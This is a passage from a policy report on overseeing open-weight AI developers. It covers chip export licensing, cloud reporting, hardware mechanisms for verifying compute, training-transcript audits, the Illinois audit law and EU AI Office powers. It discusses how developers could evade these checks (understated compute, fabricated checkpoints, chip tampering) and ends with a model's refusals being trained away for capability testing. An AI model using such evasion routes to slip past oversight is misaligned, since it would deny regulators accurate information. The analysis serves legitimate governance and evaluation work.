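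BIS has meanwhile relied on its power over the chips themselves. In guidance from May 2025, it warned sellers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the terms for selling some advanced chips to China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

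A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using data centres in third countries. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

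"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The cluster threshold in the 2024 reporting proposal was more than 130 times higher.

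Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

These rules will make data centres learn more about their customers. But as Morrison Foerster describes them, they set up a licensing system for chips and do not require anyone to report the size or dates of a training run. The November rule also formally repealed an export classification for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025.

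### Objections to reporting and record-keeping

Cloud customers may worry that reports will expose their plans to competitors. A regulator can limit this risk by collecting only totals, dates and identities, never data or code, and by restricting who sees the reports. Both 2024 proposals included confidentiality rules. Some risk remains, because a rival could learn a lot from the start date and size of a training run.

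The cost depends on how many customers a rule covers. The know-your-customer proposal covered every foreign account, including free trials. The i2Coalition (2024), an internet infrastructure trade group, called the proposal too broad and said the Commerce Department had little evidence that it would work. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal could divert money from real security work. ITIF also doubted that the checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used valid accounts.

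Both objections apply more strongly to checks on small accounts than to checks on large training runs, because a hacker may need only one rented server, while a developer needs thousands of chips for months. A rule that started at, say, 500,000 H100-hours a year would exempt nearly all customers and still cover a training run of 10^24 FLOP at ordinary efficiency.

Companies that own their data centres have no cloud provider to report them. The 2024 reporting rule dealt with this by requiring owners of large clusters to report them directly, though the owners would still be describing their own conduct. An independent check would have to come from records of chip sales or from the chips themselves.

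Foreign providers are harder to regulate. The United States can put conditions on the chips it sells them, as it did in November, but those conditions do not apply to chips made in China by Chinese companies.

US privacy law also limits what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers without a legal order. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would protect providers that want to report, but a provider could still stay silent to avoid upsetting a large customer.

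### Developers in China

The American proposals would have revealed little about today's open-weight models. The 2024 reporting rule covered only US companies and people, so DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI could have trained in China without reporting anything. American open-weight developers would have had little to report either, since none of their models with published compute figures comes close to 10^26 operations. The know-your-customer rule could have identified a Chinese developer, but only while that developer rented computing power from an American provider or its reseller.

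Some Chinese companies train or run models on American chips abroad. ABC News reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. A licensing rule for such data centres helps the United States find out who uses them. Refusing the licences may slow these developers down, but they may then move their training to China, where American officials can't get the records.

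The EU's notice requirement applies more directly to Chinese developers because it depends on where they offer the model, not where they train it. The Commission would still struggle to check the compute figure for a model trained in China, since the records of chip-hours and electricity use would be there too.

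## Checking computing claims through the chips

Developers' reports and cloud bills can be wrong or incomplete, so researchers have proposed checking them against the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for doing this by readiness, based on a review of published work. Engineers could build a mechanism rated "near-term" without fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

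| Check | What a regulator would learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns which chips | Near-term |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which program a chip ran | Requires R&D for AI training |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Requires R&D |
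| FlexHEG | Whether a training run followed agreed rules | Requires R&D |
| Re-running parts of training | Whether the declared data produced the model | Requires R&D |

### Chip registers and smuggling

A register would list each advanced chip's serial number and owner, from manufacture until the chip is scrapped. A regulator could then count an owner's chips and calculate the most computing those chips could do. About 800 Nvidia H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator could flag every owner with more chips than that.

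*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how governments could build a chip registry. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so governments could count the chips as they leave. Every company that then packages, ships or resells them would record the transfer, and if any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that the owners still had them. A list of ten million chips is a small database, so most of the cost would probably come from inspections and tracking resales.

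The record has to continue after the first sale because chips can be smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 55 days at 40% utilisation.

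Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A register could show that a chip is missing, but not where it went.

### Location checks by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

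d ≤ c · t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) and t is the round-trip time. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip registered in Singapore but running in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check therefore needs servers close to the chips, and it works only if nobody can copy the key.

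Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but not from Johor Bahru, just across the border in Malaysia. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass even if it was training a model for a customer in another country.

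Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

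Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It said the software covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single cluster would have at the reporting threshold the US proposed in 2024. The company also checks some customers' sites in person after delivery.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company declarations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

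Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its announcement later that month makes the claim that they are infeasible harder to defend, at least for approximate location.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. Faisal says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The difference matters because, unless someone inspects the site, an inventory's reliability depends on the company that keeps it.

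AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says that by 8 December the House's defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Bloomberg reported Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. The Act, which was not yet law, is meant to stop smuggling, and neither option would measure how much training a chip does.

### Secure hardware that attests what it runs

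Some chips can produce a signed statement of which software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine, then computes a hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the program changes at all. The chip signs the hash, and a regulator compares it with the hash of an approved program.

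With a suitable program, a developer could prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a certain result, or that training stayed below a compute threshold. It would not have to show the regulator its weights or data.

Nvidia's H100 chip already has the basic features needed for these checks, because cloud customers want to keep their data private. But Ansari wrote in April 2026 that these features did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support such jobs.

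Security is also harder here than in ordinary cloud computing. A regulator would rely on the chip for accurate reports about its owner, who can take it to a laboratory and try to tamper with it. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, an older secure system for ordinary processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that more research is needed to adapt such components to AI governance and protect them from tampering.

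### On-chip metering

A meter on the chip would count operations as they happen and report a signed total. This would remove the main uncertainty in estimating compute from a cloud bill, which shows chip-hours but not utilisation. The regulator would still have to combine the totals from thousands of chips and separate training from other work.

The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to understate the total.

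In a design by James Petrie, each chip would contain about 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block would stop part of the chip until the owner gets a new signed licence. Ansari doubts the blocks are large enough to include good protection against physical attacks.

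This meter would also be an off switch, and countries that import chips may not want a foreign government to control it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve licences together, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to get them into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in total. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10^22 after five and a half years. The mechanisms would therefore arrive too late to help with today's dangerous abilities, though they could still measure the largest runs of that time.

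### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), adds a second processor that checks all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. A sealed enclosure protects this processor. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its keys and may permanently disable the chip.

The second processor would apply rules the parties have agreed on and issue signed records. These could show how much compute a developer used, which data it trained on (as hashes), or that it did not perform certain operations. The design is flexible because regulators could update the rules without replacing the chips.

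Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. They expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's 2023 proposal combines records on the chip with inspections. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of it. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in order, and copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). If an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights.

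Inspectors need to check only enough chips to have a good chance of finding one that took part in an undeclared run:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here n is the number of inspections, p is the desired chance of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year. At full speed, those 314 would perform 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of the 314 will hold one from the past 30 days, so q is about 0.3%. Catching the run with 90% probability would take 771 inspections over the year.

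Smaller runs are much harder to find. For GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year. Shavit also considers a worldwide system covering ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of finding a run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

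The calculation also assumes that chips record hashes of the weights, which current chips do not. A hash from early in a run does not show that the run exceeded the limit, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, though a regulator could compensate by halving the limit it uses for inspections.

### Verifying the training history

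A transcript is useful only if the verifier can tell a true one from a false one. Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper tests:

1. Before training, the developer hashes the dataset and uses the result to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one word would change both.
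2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the verifier tests the checkpoints on 1% of the data from each segment of training. A model temporarily does better on text it has just seen, so a genuine checkpoint should do unusually well on the segment before it.
4. The verifier repeats the training for a few segments, especially suspicious ones, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's checkpoints.

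The tests before the final step used about 1.3% of the original training compute. If that share held for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, they would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $160,000 at Heim's chip price and 40% utilisation. Repeating one of the main experiment's 18 segments would have taken more, about 5.6% of the original training compute. Storage adds to the cost, since a single 16-bit copy of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights takes up 3.2 terabytes.

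The main experiment used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The tests exposed invented checkpoints and histories stitched together from two training runs. They also detected when the developer had left out as little as 5% of a segment's declared data. Undeclared data was harder to find. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment's data, the test in step 3 missed it. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating the segment confirmed the problem.

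These results are promising, but they come from a very small model, and V4-Pro has about 13,000 times as many parameters. Step 3 worked better on larger models, up to the one billion parameters tested, but less well near the end of training. Choi and colleagues call the tests an "opening proposal", not a proof, and say the tests would miss small amounts of undeclared data.

The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand. This is a serious gap for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of their reasoning ability through reinforcement learning.

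### Why two runs never match exactly

Even an honest developer can't reproduce a large training run exactly. Chips round numbers after each step of arithmetic, and the result can depend on the order in which thousands of chips add them up. The differences are tiny at first but grow as training continues. The verifier therefore restarts from a saved checkpoint, repeats only a short segment and accepts an approximate match:

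error = distance between the two results / average distance the weights moved during the segment

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance. A strict tolerance will sometimes reject an honest developer, while a loose one could let a developer hide small changes to the weights. To choose the tolerance, the verifier can repeat honest segments several times and measure how much the results vary. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training closely enough, which may be impractical if the developer used its own special chips.

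Confidentiality is another obstacle, since a full transcript contains the developer's data and code. Shavit suggests running the tests on a separate cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. The regulator would see only hashes and the result.

### Published weights as a fixed end point

Open weights make this kind of verification easier in one respect. Anyone can hash the published files, and the transcript has to end at exactly those weights. The developer of a closed model could show the verifier one model and offer customers another. If the developer of an open model published a compressed version, the verifier would also have to repeat the compression.

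For V4-Pro, a verified transcript could confirm DeepSeek's reported token count, which puts pre-training compute just below the EU threshold. The transcript would have to start from the random weights in step 1. Otherwise, the developer could present a partly trained model as the starting point and leave out the compute already used to train it.

The procedure needs no new chips. An open-weight developer could commit to its data and save checkpoints during its next pre-training run, and a verifier with suitable hardware could test them before the weights go online. A verified transcript shows how the developer made one model, but not whether the developer trained others. Finding those would still require chip records and inspections.

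### What the chip checks would miss

Most of these tools depend on chips that manufacturers have not yet made. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Owners could keep using these chips for years after better ones go on sale, though older chips gradually become less competitive.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models. Each site's regulator would see only part of the training run, so regulators would have to share records to see all of it.

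American rules do not cover Chinese companies' own chips, and this gap is growing. It matters especially for open-weight models because many of the leading ones are Chinese. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of how close Chinese chips are to Western ones. If they catch up, the United States will lose much of its power to insist on features such as on-chip meters, which may not be ready by then.

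No chip is completely tamper-proof. Ansari argues that cheating only needs to cost a company more than complying and leave traces that an inspector can find. This standard is realistic for a large company, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be slow and expensive. It is harder to meet against a state that can interfere with the chips' design or manufacture.

### After the weights are public

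Even if all these checks worked, they would mostly cover the original training, not what people do with the weights afterwards. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP by the architecture formula, or about 20 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. That is about 20 million times less than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a system designed to find runs of that size would not detect the fine-tuning, or someone running the model.

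Shavit accepts this limit. His proposal leaves out consumer chips, and he considers it ethically unacceptable to monitor people's personal computers to enforce rules on AI.

Gomes is more optimistic and argues that hardware controls could let developers distribute weights widely while regulators monitor how people use them. For example, chips could record training runs and limit large jobs that lack attestation. This might work in data centres with new chips, where it could catch someone running a modified model for many users. It would not stop someone fine-tuning a small model at home, and Gomes notes that free software makes it easy to run compressed models on consumer hardware. Extending the controls to home computers would require the monitoring that Shavit rejects, and would still miss the computers people already own.

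## What audit laws require and who carries out the audits

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. In the EU, developers bring in outside evaluators under a voluntary code, and the EU also has the power to examine models. The Illinois audit checks a company's procedures, while an EU evaluation can test the model itself.

### The Illinois audit

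Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law requires an annual audit of every "large frontier developer", meaning a company above the state's compute and revenue thresholds. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The company chooses and pays its own auditor. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

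The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must:

- state whether the company has substantially complied;
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements;
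- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest;
- describe the method and the information reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that version too, so they may learn less than the auditor did.

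Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own safety framework, but the law doesn't prohibit it from releasing a model after a bad audit.

### Compliance is not safety

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this relatively modest, because the auditor does not evaluate what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. Cooley describes AI audits more broadly, as including a check that measures to reduce risk work. The law's wording favours the narrower reading, since the audit report must cover compliance and internal controls but need not include a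 test of any model.

A company might commit in its framework to fine-tune every open-weight model on dangerous data before release and show the results to a senior committee. An auditor can then request the test records and committee minutes, and report a deviation if the company skipped the test. If the company writes only that it may consider such tests, the auditor has almost nothing to check, although the model could be just as dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found commitments this vague in several companies' existing frameworks.

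The framework must at least describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so the auditor can examine how the company decided to publish them. But the audit is annual and isn't tied to release dates. A company could publish weights in February and not receive the auditor's criticism until December, when it could help only with the next model.

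### Which open-weight developers Illinois would audit

No open-weight model with published compute figures comes close to the Illinois threshold. Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia pass the revenue test, but they would have to hire an auditor only if they trained a larger model. A closed model would also count, because the duty applies to the company.

Even then, the audit might not cover the company's open models. The law requires a framework only for frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost certainly falls below that threshold. Even if all 117 billion of its weights were active for every token, OpenAI would have needed about 142 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than four times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. An auditor could therefore confirm that OpenAI complies with the law without looking at its open-weight model, unless OpenAI chose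 to include that model in its framework.

If DeepSeek's training compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2029, about a year after the audits begin. DeepSeek would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue to be covered.

The audit duty also depends on an honest compute count, because a company that understates its training compute never has to hire an auditor. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to file annual disclosure statements from January 2027. The state's emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have filed, and if a well-known company is missing, the agency can itself impose a penalty after a hearing. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

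### External evaluation under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outsider to do so. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code commits to a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and to confirming its safety framework at least two weeks before release.

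The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule that qualified independent evaluators must assess the model unless it is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few evaluators.

The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. For an open-weight model, that version is the most informative. Unlike the Illinois audit, this evaluation examines the model and normally happens before release.

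The commitment covers only systemic-risk models. Kimi K2.5, for example, appears to fall outside it despite its high test scores. Companies that have not signed the code must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask any provider of a general-purpose model for documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

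If the information a provider supplies is insufficient, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the model to assess compliance. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

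The European Commission later set detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the machines hosting the model, up to the level the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

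For example, pre-training alone brought DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, close to the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission could use Article 91 to ask how much compute the later stages added. But a developer covered by the open-source exemption doesn't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission might have to ask a company in China directly for figures it had never had to compile.

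Testing the published weights would be easier. The AI Office can download them, run them on its own machines and modify them without asking anyone. It would still need the developer's help to see training records, earlier versions and internal test results.

The law is less clear about the period before release, which is when evaluating an open-weight model matters most. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Which duties apply to an unreleased model is therefore open to dispute.

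### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so this account comes from the recipients' side.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some of these questions make little sense for published weights, because nobody needs to steal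 them and the developer cannot see how they are used privately.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies had either not published a summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Open-weight developers may well be among them, since the open-source exemption does not remove the copyright duties.

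Virkkunen did not name any recipients. Meta and Mistral, which both publish open weights, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had been contacted. 虎嗅网 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients and notes that the Commission has not published a full list.

In November, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI is therefore one open-weight developer known to have received a request, but the questions were about recent safety incidents, not gpt-oss. None of these accounts names Nvidia or a Chinese open-weight developer.

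The office has few people to follow up the answers. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended 100 for the office's AI Safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A team of 36 might cope with 5 to 15 companies but not with hundreds of models.

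Three civil society groups complain in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They therefore want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can differ enormously in how much the auditor saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust a conclusion:

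- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
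- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing power records would let an auditor check the company's count of training compute, a check the Illinois law does not explicitly require.

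Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors cannot yet offer an audit that would detect determined and skilful deception.

The AAL framework's definition of frontier AI suits open-weight models better than a compute threshold does. It covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, and by most estimates the leading open-weight models are four to ten months behind. DeepSeek and Moonshot would therefore probably qualify for AAL-1 regardless of how much compute they used.

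Audits of open-weight models are harder to keep up to date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true, with automated monitoring to detect changes. A closed developer can monitor its own API, but nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of an open model. Findings that depend on the model's safeguards stop applying to any copy from which someone removes them. Auditors of an open-weight model should therefore assume from the start that users will modify it.

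### Finding auditors and keeping them independent

Industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill's audit requirement as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York legislators had already dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation in which industry was heavily involved.

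The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty will create demand for qualified auditors. This is plausible for compliance checks, which resemble other corporate audits, but less so for tests of dangerous capabilities, which require rare expertise. Demand may also rise before 2028, since the six companies in September's federal accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

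The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. Trial audits would also give auditors practice. However, Cooley warns that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which may make companies reluctant to commission more audits than the law requires.

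Cost is a smaller problem for the companies Illinois covers. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost such a company at most 1% of its annual revenue. The same audit would cost 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million a year, the minimum at which the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit. Many open-weight developers earn little from their models, so an audit requirement with a low revenue threshold would burden them most.

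Independence is more difficult. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues propose:

- standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor;
- disclosure of financial relationships;
- waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies;
- a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, under standards that the government approves, like the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies;
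- new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and the proposals would probably increase demand for those organisations' work. That is a reason for someone else to write the accreditation rules, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

The EU avoids part of the problem when it uses Article 92, because the Commission appoints the experts. It considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider being evaluated can object to an expert but cannot choose one. However, a strict reading of the contract criterion could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who gained their experience by working with AI companies.

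### Developers no auditor can compel

A volunteer group that publishes a fine-tuned model has no revenue to pay a fine and perhaps no legal identity. A foreign laboratory may have both but ignore a judgment from an Illinois court. The European Commission has more influence over foreign companies that want to do business in the EU.

**Government evaluators** can test published weights without the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute has already measured the hacking skills of models from Z.AI and DeepSeek. Evaluators can use such tests to warn defenders and businesses, but the testing starts after release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies before release, but this works only where the government has authority over the company. Governments also have to compete for staff. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter credit the British institute's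 success to much higher pay than usual, active headhunting and faster hiring.

**Shared test suites** would help developers that cannot afford their own. The code of practice encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. A small team could run a common set of tests before uploading its weights. Some questions would have to stay private, because developers could train a model to pass a fully public set. The most dangerous material, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, would also have to stay with trusted evaluators.

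Some rules and proposals phase in duties or scale them to the developer. Illinois gave companies until 2028 to comply, the EU code allows simpler compliance for small firms, and Brundage and colleagues reserve the higher assurance levels for the leading companies. The risk with open weights is that a small developer with light duties can still publish a very capable model, so reducing paperwork for small developers makes more sense than reducing the testing they must do.

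Buyers can also press developers that regulators cannot reach to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter requirements for fields such as health and defence. A Chinese laboratory that wanted European hospitals to use its open model would then have a commercial reason to invite an auditor, even if no law required one. A hospital could also commission its own audit of the published weights, though the auditor would not see how the laboratory had trained them.

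## Testing models whose safeguards can be removed

Auditors can badly underestimate what an open-weight model can do if they test only the published version. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on questions about biological threats that require long written answers, and the model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy that no longer refused, and this copy beat the experts' score of about 20%.

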